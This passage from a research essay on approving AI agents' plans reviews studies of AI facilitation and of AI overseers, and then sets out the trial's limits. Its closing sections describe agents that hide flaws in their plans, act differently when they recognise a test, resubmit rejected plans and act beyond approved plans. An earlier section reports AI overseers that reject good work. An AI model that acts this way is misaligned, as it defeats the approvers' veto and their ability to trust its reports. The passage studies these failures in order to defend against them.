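A newer trial found a larger effect but doesn't show whether devil's advocacy caused it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hiring task. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. An AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

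A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from more agreement rather than better judgement. To measure what the devil's advocate contributed, the researchers would have to run the same system with that part switched off.

The trial may still be useful for omitted flaws. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI. If one member of a review panel knows about the network restriction in another team's wiki, getting that person to speak could help more than asking everyone to imagine failures.

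### AI overseers that reject more good work

AI reviewers can also become stricter without becoming better. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. One user, for instance, wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one, and when it failed, the model always had a customer review that revealed the failure.

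The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the "trace", the recommending AI's account of the checks it claimed to have made. In the most elaborate trace, the AI claimed to have specifically verified one requirement, which was the one that a bad recommendation failed. The table combines the results for all five overseers when the reviews did not identify the restaurant.

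| Trace | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Overseers shown an impressive account of checks rejected much more correct work but didn't miss more errors, though one might have expected the account to lull them into accepting bad work. The rejection rates are firmer evidence than the nearly flat d′. When overseers catch almost every bad recommendation, d′ depends heavily on the correction for zero counts, and the catch rate has little room to improve.

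Much of the problem came from how the researchers displayed the evidence. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer wrote that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews eliminated this objection and cut one model's false-rejection rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. Three models still became stricter as the traces grew, while two Claude models changed little. The model with the highest false-rejection rate reported almost the same average confidence for wrong rejections (94.4 out of 100) as for correct acceptances (94.9).

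Chen and colleagues calculate that when half the recommendations are bad, providing a detailed trace instead of none is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a wrong rejection. That threshold rises as bad recommendations become rarer, reaching about 360 times when 4% are bad, as in the plan trial.

The experiment tested only visible flaws, so it doesn't show whether an elaborate explanation could hide a flaw that the overseer has to look for. It also had no human participants. Human approvers might find a long account of checks reassuring, so a trial of plan approval should include such an account as a condition for both human and AI reviewers.

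### Limits of the trial

The trial measures how approvers respond to flaws the testers thought of. A second team could write different kinds of flaw, without seeing the first set, to test whether the benefit carries over to them. Audits of approved plans can also turn up new kinds of flaw. Some errors will still escape because they are in the instructions themselves. If a company's policy wrongly tells the agent to erase older records, a plan to erase them will pass any check against that policy. Ghanem argues that only the people who own the requirement can decide whether it is right.

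Approvers also can't reject a plan because of a consequence that nobody could have foreseen, and neither reflection nor a better reviewer would change that. An organization can limit the damage from a wrong approval by running the plan on a copy of the system first, trying it on a few customers, or making sure that someone can undo it. It is still worth checking that the consequence was unforeseeable, because another team may have known about it and could have reviewed the plan.

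Testers write or edit the plans used in a trial, so the results don't show how often an AI agent proposes bad plans in ordinary work or how well it disguises them. An agent could also explain its plans fully when it recognises a test and omit things later. Testers can prepare for this by making some explanations as misleading as they can. Auditors can also compare a random sample of ordinary plans with the files the agent had read, to see what it left out. They should choose the sample after the agent has submitted its plans, so the agent can't know which ones they will check.

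Finally, a safeguard that improves judgement achieves little if the approver has no effective veto. Even if no manager overrules the approver, the agent might resubmit the plan until someone accepts it, or do something that wasn't in the plan. *Waypoint* cites an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. It also cites interviews with developers who assumed agents would keep to the plan and so reviewed the code less carefully.

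Someone can follow up a sample of rejected plans to see whether the action went ahead anyway, and software can block actions that the approved plan doesn't include. Suppose safeguard B raises the share of bad plans that approvers reject from 30% to 50%, but a third of the rejected plans go ahead anyway. The organisation then stops only 33% of bad plans, barely more than the 30% it would stop without the safeguard if every rejection held.
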